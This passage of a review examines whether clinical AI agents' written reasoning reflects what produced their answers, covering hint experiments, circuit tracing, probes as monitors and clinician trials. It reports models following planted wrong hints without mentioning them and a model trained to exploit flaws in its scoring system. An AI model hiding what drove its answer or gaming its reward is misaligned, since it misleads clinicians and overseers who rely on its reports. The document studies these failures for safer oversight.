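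Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions from the same source. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. By this measure, 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary overall, with 21.2% necessary when the model's answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. The researchers call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

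An example from Afolabi and colleagues shows why removing text that a model quoted may not change its answer. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and an abnormality in his white blood cells, and the question asks for the diagnosis. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", which the model had quoted. The next sentence still said that he had "been hospitalized multiple times due to his bacterial infections", so the model had the same information as before and could be expected to give the same answer.

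Other removals may change the answer by accident. Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question without changing its clinical content, and recorded how often the answer changed. Comparing that rate with the rate for removals gives a rough idea of how many of the changes after removals might be noise.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
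|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had cited. The comparison isn't exact, because rewording alters more of the text than a single removal. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that the models had used every concept in the 23.3%.

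Afolabi and colleagues write that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but their data do not support this. ChatGPT corrected itself after 31% of removals on questions it had got wrong, and lost the right answer after only 5% of removals on questions it had got right. But it had got only eight questions (8%) wrong, so 100 removals spread evenly over the questions would produce about 2.5 corrections (0.08 × 31) and 4.6 new errors (0.92 × 5). This is consistent with the fall in its accuracy from 92% to 90%.

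### When either of two findings is enough

Suppose a patient asks for ibuprofen. The record shows a bleeding stomach ulcer last month and very poor kidney function, and either would be a good reason to refuse. An agent advises against the drug and cites both. The table compares an agent that bases its advice on these findings with one that advises against ibuprofen for every patient.

| Findings left in the record | Agent that uses the findings | Agent that always refuses |
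|---|---|---|
| Ulcer and poor kidney function | Advises against | Advises against |
| Ulcer only | Advises against | Advises against |
| Poor kidney function only | Advises against | Advises against |
| Neither | Allows it | Advises against |

If researchers remove one finding at a time, the advice never changes, so both findings score as unused. The first agent's explanation gets zero out of two even though it is completely accurate. The second agent, which never looked at the record, gets the same score. The two agents can be distinguished only in the last row, where both findings are removed.

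The test measures whether a finding was necessary:

A(all findings except i) ≠ A(all findings)

where A is the agent's answer. An explanation usually claims only that the finding contributed. To test that properly, researchers would have to try combinations, and five findings already have 32 of them. The Shapley value behind SHAP does average over combinations, and would give the ulcer and the kidneys half the credit each.

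Redundancy could also produce the correctness paradox. Exam writers tend to supply several clues to the same disease, so removing any one of them often leaves a correct answer unchanged. When a model answers wrongly, it is more likely to have been nearly undecided between options, so a small change can alter its answer. Bolla and colleagues found that fewer concepts tended to be necessary when a model answered the same question consistently across repeated runs (a correlation of −0.47), and that more were necessary on harder questions. Either shortcuts or redundant clues on easy questions would explain both results, and removing one concept at a time cannot show which is responsible.

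Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their removals may leave redundant clues in place. Afolabi and colleagues describe their 10% figure as a lower bound, because removing single steps misses interactions between them. The true share of cited findings that contributed to the answers could therefore be much higher than either study reports, so these results don't show that models make up 77% or 90% of their reasons.

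### Following a hint without mentioning it

Redundancy is much less of a problem when researchers add the influence themselves. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question, stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT chose it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases. The researchers detected no mention of it by ChatGPT or Gemini.

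These results are the most damaging in the three studies, because the hint was the only thing that changed. If a model switches to the hinted diagnosis but explains it only by the patient's symptoms, its explanation omits what changed its answer. Claude followed wrong hints about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned them.

Some of this behaviour is defensible, because the user's instructions included the hint and presented it as the correct answer. A student might well write down an answer the examiner read out. A reviewer should worry instead about the failure to mention the hint. That finding is limited too, because software searched for phrases such as "according to the hint" and could miss subtler wording. The explanations were also only two to four sentences long. Models of this type can reason at length before they begin the visible reply, and the study did not examine that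 text.

A less direct influence had almost no effect. The researchers showed each model three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different correct option. The models chose B only 1–2% of the time, so there was almost no influence for them to disclose in their explanations.

The hint results suggest that the doctor who told an agent that a headache was probably migraine learns little if the agent agrees. The models chose the hinted answer in 99–100% of cases when the hint was correct, but Gemini also chose it in 85% of cases when the hint was wrong, and ChatGPT in 74%. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is therefore between 1.16 (0.99 ÷ 0.85, for Gemini) and 1.35 (1.00 ÷ 0.74, for ChatGPT). A doctor who was 80% sure before asking should be only 82–84% sure after the model agrees.

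Without a hint, ChatGPT was right 91% of the time, so it picked any particular wrong option at most 9% of the time. The ratio is then at least 10, and the same doctor could go from 80% to about 98%. The numbers would differ in a real consultation, because "probably a migraine" is a weaker hint than a line stating the correct answer. But the comparison shows how much less useful a second opinion can be when the doctor includes their own opinion in the question, and ChatGPT's explanations would not have warned the doctor of this.

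### When the answer depends on the reasoning

All three studies used exam-type questions and gave the models no tools. Many of the models were small, and the commercial ones dated from 2025 or earlier. These conditions may make it unusually likely that the stated reasoning plays no part in producing the answer, because a model that has learned to associate silver hair and infections with a rare syndrome can answer without working anything out.

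Tasks that take many steps are different because a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next piece of text. For a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text becomes part of how it gets the answer. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a version of the hint experiment with hints too complicated to use without working through them. The models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hints. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's reasoning is less useful for detecting what it is doing. Evidence from older models may therefore be too reassuring.

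*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) provides medical evidence that reasoning can control an answer. The researchers tested two small models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, on questions about radiology images. A model might write that the heart looks enlarged and then answer "yes". The researchers changed one clinical detail in that reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer, then let the model finish. LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, so noise cannot explain the result.

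When they gave the models the same edited text as outside evidence, the answers followed it less often, in 33.3% and 55.9% of cases. How researchers deliver an edit can therefore determine whether a model looks faithful. The kind of edit matters too. Xu and colleagues deleted steps or altered numbers, which may not have affected the conclusion, while Bhowal and Mahanta changed the detail the answer depended on.

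Still, the reasoning in this experiment was very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and it often stated the answer. If the reasoning describes the heart as not enlarged, an answer of "no" is merely consistent with it. The experiment does not show how the model originally came to write "enlarged". The reasoning also had weaker control over left and right, a distinction that matters a great deal in medicine. When the researchers swapped the two, the answers changed to match in only 17% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 47% for MedGemma.

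Much of the work hospitals want from language models may not need written reasoning. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical text, such as classifying notes and extracting diagnoses. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the overall scores of 86.3% of the models. GPT-4o's score fell by 8% and DeepSeek-R1's by about 5%. If a model extracts a diagnosis from a note just as well without written reasoning, a reviewer has little reason to assume that the reasoning produced the result. But the lower scores also show that writing the steps changed some answers.

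Agents may widen the gap between stated reasoning and what produced the answer. When an agent uses a calculator for creatinine clearance, it no longer has to write out the intermediate results. The pharmacist can check the calculator's result, but the rest of the stated reasoning is mostly the weighing of one finding against another, which a model can often do without writing anything.

### Whether the agent used what it retrieved

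An agent can also search for the right evidence, receive it, and still make the wrong diagnosis. *CDEG* (Dai, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work through hospital cases by requesting the history, tests and scans a piece at a time. In 59 of the 117 runs that ended in a wrong diagnosis (50.4%), the agent had not collected the decisive evidence. In 44 (37.6%) it had collected the evidence but not taken proper account of it, and in the other 14 the evidence conflicted.

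In the 44 cases, a process reviewer who checked only whether the agent ran sensible searches and received accurate results would miss the error. To catch it, the reviewer would have to read the results and form an independent view of the diagnosis. The figures cover only wrong diagnoses, so they don't measure how often an agent reached the right one while ignoring evidence it had retrieved.

Dai and colleagues then tried to correct such failures with prompts based on earlier cases. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash diagnosed 41.5% of 200 cases correctly on its own. Its accuracy rose to 47.5% when prompts told it to reconsider evidence it already had, and to 53% when they could also send it to look for missing evidence. The first improvement suggests that the agent had been neglecting evidence that could have changed its diagnosis. But a general instruction to reflect on its reasoning raised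 accuracy to 47%, so pointing to particular evidence may have added little.

Their method also tests whether a piece of evidence matters. It adds the evidence to a case, or draws attention to it, and checks which of two diagnoses another model, GPT-5.5, then prefers. This is a reasonable way to find evidence that deserves attention, but it does not show which evidence the original agent used, because a different model makes the judgement.

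To test the agent itself, researchers can change what a tool returns. Recall the agent that recommended a lower dose of enoxaparin and gave a creatinine clearance of 24 as its reason. The harness can run the same case again and return a clearance of 90 instead. Because an agent's answers vary from run to run, the researchers would repeat both versions and compare them:

effect = P(lower dose | clearance 24) − P(lower dose | clearance 90)

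If the agent recommends the lower dose in all ten runs with the real clearance value and in one of ten with the altered value, the clearance clearly matters and the stated reason is probably right. If it recommends the lower dose in every run of both versions, it may be copying last week's discharge letter.

Replacing the clearance value works better here than removing it. If it were removed, the letter alone would still support the lower dose, so the agent's advice would stay the same even if it normally used both. Changing the clearance to 90 makes the calculation conflict with the letter, so the researchers can see which one the agent follows. The agent might still treat conflicting sources differently from sources that agree. A hospital could run this test on old records before it adopts an agent, and repeat it when the vendor changes the model.

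### Whether the evidence supports what the agent wrote

An easier check is to compare the agent's statements with its log. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TRACE, that keeps an "evidence bank" of every tool call, its inputs and its result. The agent writes a thought before each new action, and a language model judges whether that thought follows from the evidence collected so far. If an agent has retrieved a weight of 70 kg but writes that the patient weighs 50 kg, TRACE should flag the sentence.

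The researchers tested the method by inserting unsupported thoughts into runs of general, non-clinical tasks. Five models classified 94–96% of the steps correctly with the evidence bank, and 89–95% when they judged the whole run without it. The weakest of the five, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 90% to 94%. Real errors may be harder to spot than the inserted thoughts.

TRACE also flags anything an agent adds from its own knowledge, even if it is true. It should therefore catch an invented patient weight, which Vineis and colleagues' method would label "self-grounded" and count as a match.

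A thought can pass this check and still be unfaithful. "The clearance is 24, so the lower dose is appropriate" follows from the log even if the agent relied on the letter instead. The method's efficiency score has the same limit. For that score, a language model selects the smallest set of evidence that would justify the final answer, but the agent may have reached the answer some other way.

Citations need a similar check, because a real source may not support the agent's claim. In 2025, researchers at Stanford tested seven language models on medical questions with SourceCheckup, an automated system that compares each statement with its cited source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. Specialised systems may do better. DeepRare, a rare-disease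 system, had a reference accuracy of 95.4%, though the two studies measured different things.

A reviewer can find an unsupported citation by opening the source, if the agent links to the exact passage. Suppose an agent says that a guideline recommends 30 mg of enoxaparin, but the linked passage gives that dose only for patients with poor kidney function. A pharmacist who opens the link can then check whether this patient has poor kidney function. This works even if the agent chose 30 mg before it retrieved the guideline.

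### Trusting the log and the narration separately

These experiments concern the model's account of why it acted. They give clinicians no reason to doubt the trace's log of searches, inputs and results, so a hospital can rely on that log even if it distrusts the model's account.

Stated reasoning that did not produce the answer can still help a pharmacist by pointing to something to check, such as the patient's kidney function. This is compatible with Bolla and colleagues' recommendation to treat a model's explanations as hypotheses about its reasoning, not as evidence of it.

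The agent's narration is least reliable on questions that can't be answered from a log, such as whether a low oxygen level would have changed the agent's conclusion about a pulmonary embolism. The doctor's suggestion may also have influenced the agent even if the narration doesn't mention it, so a doctor who wants an independent opinion should leave the suggestion out of the first request.

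## Whether a model's internals can be read well enough to use

An agent's written reasons may not reflect what produced its answer, so evidence from inside the model could in principle replace them. To help in clinical review, that evidence must be accurate for the patient at hand, arrive within minutes, before the clinician signs the prescription, and be understandable without training in machine learning. It must also bear on something the clinician can do, such as ordering a scan, correcting an input or asking a colleague.

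The doctor who suggested migraine would only need to be told that the model agreed mainly because she had suggested it. She would then ignore the agreement and rely on her own examination. Researchers have established something similar for an arithmetic problem, but it took hours of work on a short prompt.

### How much circuit tracing explains

Circuit tracing comes closest to supplying that sentence. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for a quarter of their prompts, but that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

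*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's neurons with features and measured how closely the features reproduced the neurons' output. The error was 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% on a smaller 18-layer model. Despite the lower error, the replacement for the smaller model chose the same next word as the original for only 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

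On a particular prompt, error terms make up the difference, and the researchers calculated how much of the answer depends on them. Let A hold the strength of each direct connection in the graph, scaled so that every node's inputs add up to 1. The influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

In one example graph from the 18-layer model, about 80% of the input to the important nodes came from features or the words of the prompt, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt. The second figure is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input is explained at each step, only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) is explained after two steps.

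Error terms are a bigger problem when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. Clinical notes full of abbreviations and typing errors might cause similar problems.

The original method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. When the researchers asked in which year the Second World War ended, with three options, the graph showed that the model answered B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year. This matters for agents because much of their work is finding the relevant item in a long input. If an agent copied its enoxaparin dose from last week's discharge letter, a graph might show that the dose came from the letter, but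 not why the model used the letter instead of the calculator's result.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added an account of attention to the graphs. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, announced circuit tracing with attention in spring 2026. The success rate of one in four predates both and may have improved since.

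### The time one explanation takes

Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, an experienced reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours. Testing that picture on the original model takes longer. Anthropic reported that prompts of only tens of words take a few hours of human effort.

Much of that effort goes into sorting related features into groups by hand, which language models can now do. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. The model found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Another automated pipeline, described in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation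 via Probe Prompting* (2025), takes 14 to 24 minutes per circuit on a single graphics processor.

That is nearly fast enough to use on a ward, but the Dallas questions are one sentence long and have a known intermediate step. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traces circuits in a two-billion-parameter model, skips any prompt longer than 550 characters, a limit that a short referral letter would exceed.

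Explaining an agent's output also takes many graphs, because each graph covers only one piece of output, usually a single word or part of one, from one call to the model. In the constructed enoxaparin case with the outdated weight, the model produced four tool calls and a recommendation. Explaining one word from each would take an expert five to ten hours, or an automated pipeline 70 to 120 minutes working on them one at a time. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, all five would succeed about once in a thousand runs (0.25⁵). In practice, successes may cluster, and a reviewer would rarely need all five. But an agent's output can involve many more calls to the model, and Kantor's upper estimate was thousands.

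A graph also traces an output back only as far as its own prompt. The graph for the final recommendation might lead back to the clearance of 41, but the calculator produced that number from a weight that an earlier call had retrieved. The pharmacist would need the trace to connect the clearance to that weight.

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see what changes, takes a lot of computation to apply to a whole model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that testing every component requires a separate run for each one. A model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads would need 5,120 runs to test the heads alone.

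Probes are much faster. Once trained, a probe adds almost nothing to the model's response time, so it could run at the bedside if its result were accurate and someone could act on it.

### Whether reading an error makes it possible to correct it

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on clinical triage, picking out patients who need urgent care. They used 400 short cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a drug interaction, an obstetric emergency or a risk of suicide. A physician wrote 200, and the other 200 were de-identified messages from patient encounters in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians decided which cases contained hazards.

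Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). The researchers then trained probes on its activations to separate hazards from harmless cases. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case 98.2% of the time. The model apparently contained the information needed to recognise most of the hazards, even though it flagged fewer than half.

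They next tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's activations while it answered. Three methods used Qwen: raising the activity of sparse-autoencoder features associated with hazards, patching activations at one layer, and steering the model along a direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones. The fourth used Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in bottleneck of 33,732 medical concepts. They counted its results only on the physician-written cases.

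| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activations patched, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steered along the separating direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
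| Qwen: steered along the separating direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling results are the most discouraging for anyone hoping to correct a model by editing its concepts. Changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones, and the best-performing hazard setting switched the relevant concepts off, which should have made the model less sensitive to hazards. The concepts seem to have had little effect on the model's answers, since 99.92% of their activations were close to zero. A radiologist who corrected a concept in such a model could not be confident that the answer would change for the right reason.

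Strong steering would raise the number of hazards Qwen detected from 65 to 80 of 144, although Qwen would still miss 60 of the 79 it originally missed. This may be optimistic, because the researchers calculated the steering direction from the same 144 cases they tested it on. The comparison also leaves out the 256 harmless cases, where steering could cause false alarms.

The failure of the sparse-autoencoder features is weaker evidence against the technique in general. No ready-made autoencoder existed for Qwen 2.5 7B, so Basu and colleagues trained one on the 400 cases. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to isolate a few concepts at a time, but this one had an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features active at once, compared with 235 of 30 million in the replacement model for Haiku.

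Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1% from 98.2% to get a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model "knows" and what it does, but the two figures measure different things. The 98.2% describes how well a score ranks pairs of cases, and the 45.1% is the share of hazards the model flagged. The software that searched the answers for urgent wording also missed some warnings, and a refined version put Qwen's detection rate at 73%.

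The mix of cases may have helped the probe too. Physician-written cases supplied 132 of the 144 hazards, while real messages supplied 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that recognised only the style of writing, and nothing about medicine, would therefore have an AUROC of about 83%:

(132 ÷ 144 + 188 ÷ 256) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.83

The actual probe did considerably better than that, so in some cases it probably detected the hazard itself. But its performance on real messages alone could be well below 98%.

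Other studies have found similar gaps. In *MedProb* (2026), probes on general-purpose models that read medical images answered questions more accurately than the same models did when prompted. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports the same kind of gap on non-clinical questions about cause and effect. The probes' advantage may come partly from training, because researchers fit a probe to labelled examples of the task it will perform.

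### A probe as an alarm

Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person, instead of trying to make the model correct itself. This is the most practical use of internals in their study. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages and 6% describe a hazard, as in the Medicaid sample. A monitor that caught 90% of the hazards and wrongly flagged 5% of the other messages (both rates are invented) would flag 54 hazards and 47 harmless messages. A nurse could read all 101 the same morning.

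Such an alarm would be fast and easy to act on, but the nurse would learn only that a message needed attention and would have to find the drug interaction herself. The clinic should also compare the monitor with an ordinary classifier trained on the text of the messages. If the classifier did as well, nobody would need access to the model's activations.

### Whether the same features appear twice

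Explanations that name features have a further problem. Training a sparse autoencoder begins from random numbers, so researchers who repeat it from a different random start, or seed, may get different features from the same model.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied a small model of 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a coded health record rather than text. Only 21% of the autoencoder features recurred across three seeds, compared with 30% in earlier work on language models. The strongest single predictor of death was a feature that combined high troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a raised white-cell count. A clinician would find that feature convincing, but Sainsbury and colleagues warn that individual features are illustrative and not robust biomarkers. Two hospitals that trained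 their own autoencoders on the same model could receive different explanations for the same patient.

Translating activations into features can also lose information. In one database, the features predicted death from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records with an AUROC of 0.836, lower than both the model's untranslated activations (0.914) and a simple count of the codes in the record (0.864). In a second database, the loss was small, with an AUROC of 0.871 for the features and 0.880 for the activations.

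*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across many models and autoencoders, the stable features carried most of the useful signal and the unstable ones had little individual effect. The unstable features tended to be different ways of dividing up the same structure. An auditor could therefore train several autoencoders and report only the features that recur. This may not be enough for the medical model, though, because the features that drove its predictions varied from seed to seed.

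### Comparing internals with stated reasoning

Internal methods would be especially valuable if they could show when an agent's written reasons leave out what drove its answer. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (revised 1 October 2026), Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) looked for clinical studies of this. They found none that measured how a model's internal reasoning differed from its written reasoning, or that tested whether internal representations caused its answers. They found such work only outside medicine. Their search was limited because a single reviewer screened the sources and kept no complete log.

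Several medical studies come close to measuring how often a model's internals diverge from its written reasons. Basu and colleagues and *MedProb* compare a model's internals with its answers, not with its reasons. Bhowal and Mahanta edited the written reasoning of two models to see whether their answers followed it. The closest may be Lindsey and colleagues, who set a traced graph beside the model's written rationale in two cases, one on preeclampsia and one on heart failure. Two textbook cases are a demonstration and cannot show how often the graph and the rationale diverge.

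A suitable method exists for general text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits for selected words in a model's reasoning and combines them into a graph for each sentence. A medical version could start with cases in which a doctor suggests a diagnosis. Researchers would suppress the model's representation of the suggestion and record whether the answer changed, then estimate

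P(the reasons omit the suggestion | suppressing it changes the answer)

The hint experiments already give a similar figure, but only for influences that researchers plant.

### Who can look inside

Most hospitals could not run any of these tests on a closed model. The vendor's service receives and returns text, while the parameters and activations stay on the vendor's computers. The hospital can rerun cases with altered inputs, but it cannot train a probe, trace a circuit, or check an internal explanation that the vendor supplies.

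With an open model, the hospital can record every activation, but it still needs suitable tools. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, draws graphs and lets users change features to test them, but only for models that already have trained transcoders, the components that supply the features. Ameisen and colleagues warn that training their version requires significant upfront cost and effort. Neuronpedia's announcements since late 2025 cover several open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma family.

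A hospital that chose a model because it could be inspected might have to accept a less capable one. It would also have to recheck its probes and features after every update, because a direction that represented "hazard" in the old version might represent something else in the new one.

### Use before deployment

Supporters of internal methods can accept these points about the bedside and still defend their use by developers, outside auditors and regulators. An auditor can spend weeks on a model, negotiate access to its parameters, and hire people who know how to read a graph. That effort is spread over every patient the agent will see. Auditors can also act on what they find by requesting retraining, restricting the model's uses or refusing to approve it. Basu and colleagues think retraining might succeed where their interventions failed, because it changes how the model produces its answers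 instead of disturbing the process midway.

An audit of a model's internals might look for habits learned in training. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. One flaw was that the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the flaws were active in every conversation the researchers examined between a user and the assistant, even when the conversation had nothing to do with the flaws. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model answered "vegetables" instead. A medical model could acquire a similar habit, such as recommending a particular test, and auditors could find it once instead of patient by patient. In this experiment, though, the researchers already knew which habits to look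 for.

Automation helps auditors more than clinicians, because auditors can choose short test cases and wait for results. Patel and colleagues used their pipeline to annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, then used a language model to pick out the ones worth a person's attention. *ADAG* (2026), another system that describes circuits automatically, includes harmful medical advice among its test tasks.

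Finding nothing is weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method would very probably miss important computations, so a clean result should change an auditor's mind only modestly. Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous habit, and their method would detect it a quarter of the time, with no false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance is still

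(0.20 × 0.75) ÷ (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 16%

With a method that detected the habit 90% of the time, it would fall to about 2%.

A positive finding is more useful, because auditors can confirm it without relying on the internal method. If the graphs suggest that a model defers to the referring doctor, auditors can run several hundred cases with and without the doctor's opinion and count how many answers change. The developer could then withhold that opinion from the agent until it has given its own, which would benefit the clinician without requiring them to see a graph.

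Basu and colleagues want regulators to require empirical evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors. For an audit, a developer could plant faults in several copies of a model and give the copies to two teams, only one of which has access to the internals. If both teams found the same faults, the internal methods would have added nothing to ordinary testing.

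## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Researchers can also plant faults to test the people who review an agent's work. An explanation helps if clinicians who see it reject more of the agent's wrong recommendations without rejecting more of its correct ones, though many studies measure something easier.

### Liking, trusting and telling right from wrong

Researchers often ask clinicians whether an explanation was helpful, or whether they trust the system more after reading it. Clinicians can say yes to both and still make worse decisions. What matters for patients is how well they separate right outputs from wrong ones:

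D = P(accept | output right) − P(accept | output wrong)

A clinician who accepts everything scores 0, and so does one who rejects everything. One who makes no mistakes scores 1.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong (all numbers here are invented). Without an explanation, clinicians accept 90% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, so D, the difference between these rates, is 0.50. With an explanation, they trust the agent more and accept 95% and 60%, so D falls to 0.35. They reject 45 fewer correct recommendations, but 20 more errors reach patients. In a survey, these clinicians would probably still rate the explanation as a success.

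### Heat maps and a biased model

The best-known trial of explanations for clinicians, a randomised study that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, predates AI agents. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the image regions that had influenced the model. For the biased model, these regions were often irrelevant to the diagnosis.

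The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The heat maps contained evidence of the bias, but most clinicians did not use it to discount the model's prediction.

Experienced doctors also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced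 radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

This tendency to accept automated advice and disregard contrary information is called automation bias. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were given no explanations, so it shows the size of the problem but not whether explanations would reduce it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently, which is a reason to give them something they can check quickly.

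### Radiologists who read a model's reasoning

Unlike a heat map, written reasoning makes claims that a doctor can compare with the image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this helps. They gave each of 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Every case included a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses without options to choose from.

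Researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw little or no explanation, though the interval for that difference nearly reached zero (0.3 to 14.2).

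Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to the radiologists becoming better at judging whether the model was right. Their figures for how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly support this.

| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed it when diagnosis and explanation were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
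| Followed when only the diagnosis was right | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed when only the explanation was right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed when both were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the reasoning rejected far more wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list of five, but about as many as those who saw only the diagnosis. Based on case counts worked back from the percentages, radiologists followed about 28% of the wrong diagnoses and 89% of the right ones when they saw only the diagnosis, and about 30% and 92% when they also saw the reasoning. D, the difference between the two rates, was therefore about 0.61 with only the diagnosis and 0.62 with the reasoning.

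The 7.2-point gain came entirely from assessments in which the model was right and the radiologist agreed. These made up about 74% of all assessments with reasoning (0.80 × 92.4%) and 67% with the bare diagnosis (0.75 × 88.9%). More than half of the gain arose because GPT-4 was right more often when prompted to reason, and the rest because radiologists accepted more of its right answers.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning group still did better. When they kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this restriction left fewer cases and removed those in which the model's help mattered most. The trial is good evidence that radiologists benefit from a model that reasons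 in writing, but weak evidence that reading the reasoning helps them catch its mistakes.

Radiologists still followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the reasoning given for it contained a mistake. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the image and ignored the text. That is sensible when the diagnosis is right, but it means that their agreement is weak evidence that they checked the reasoning.

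The radiologists rated the AI's help about equally useful in all three formats, even though the group that saw its reasoning was 9.7 points more accurate than the group that saw the list of five. A hospital therefore could not have identified the most effective format by asking its doctors which one they found helpful.

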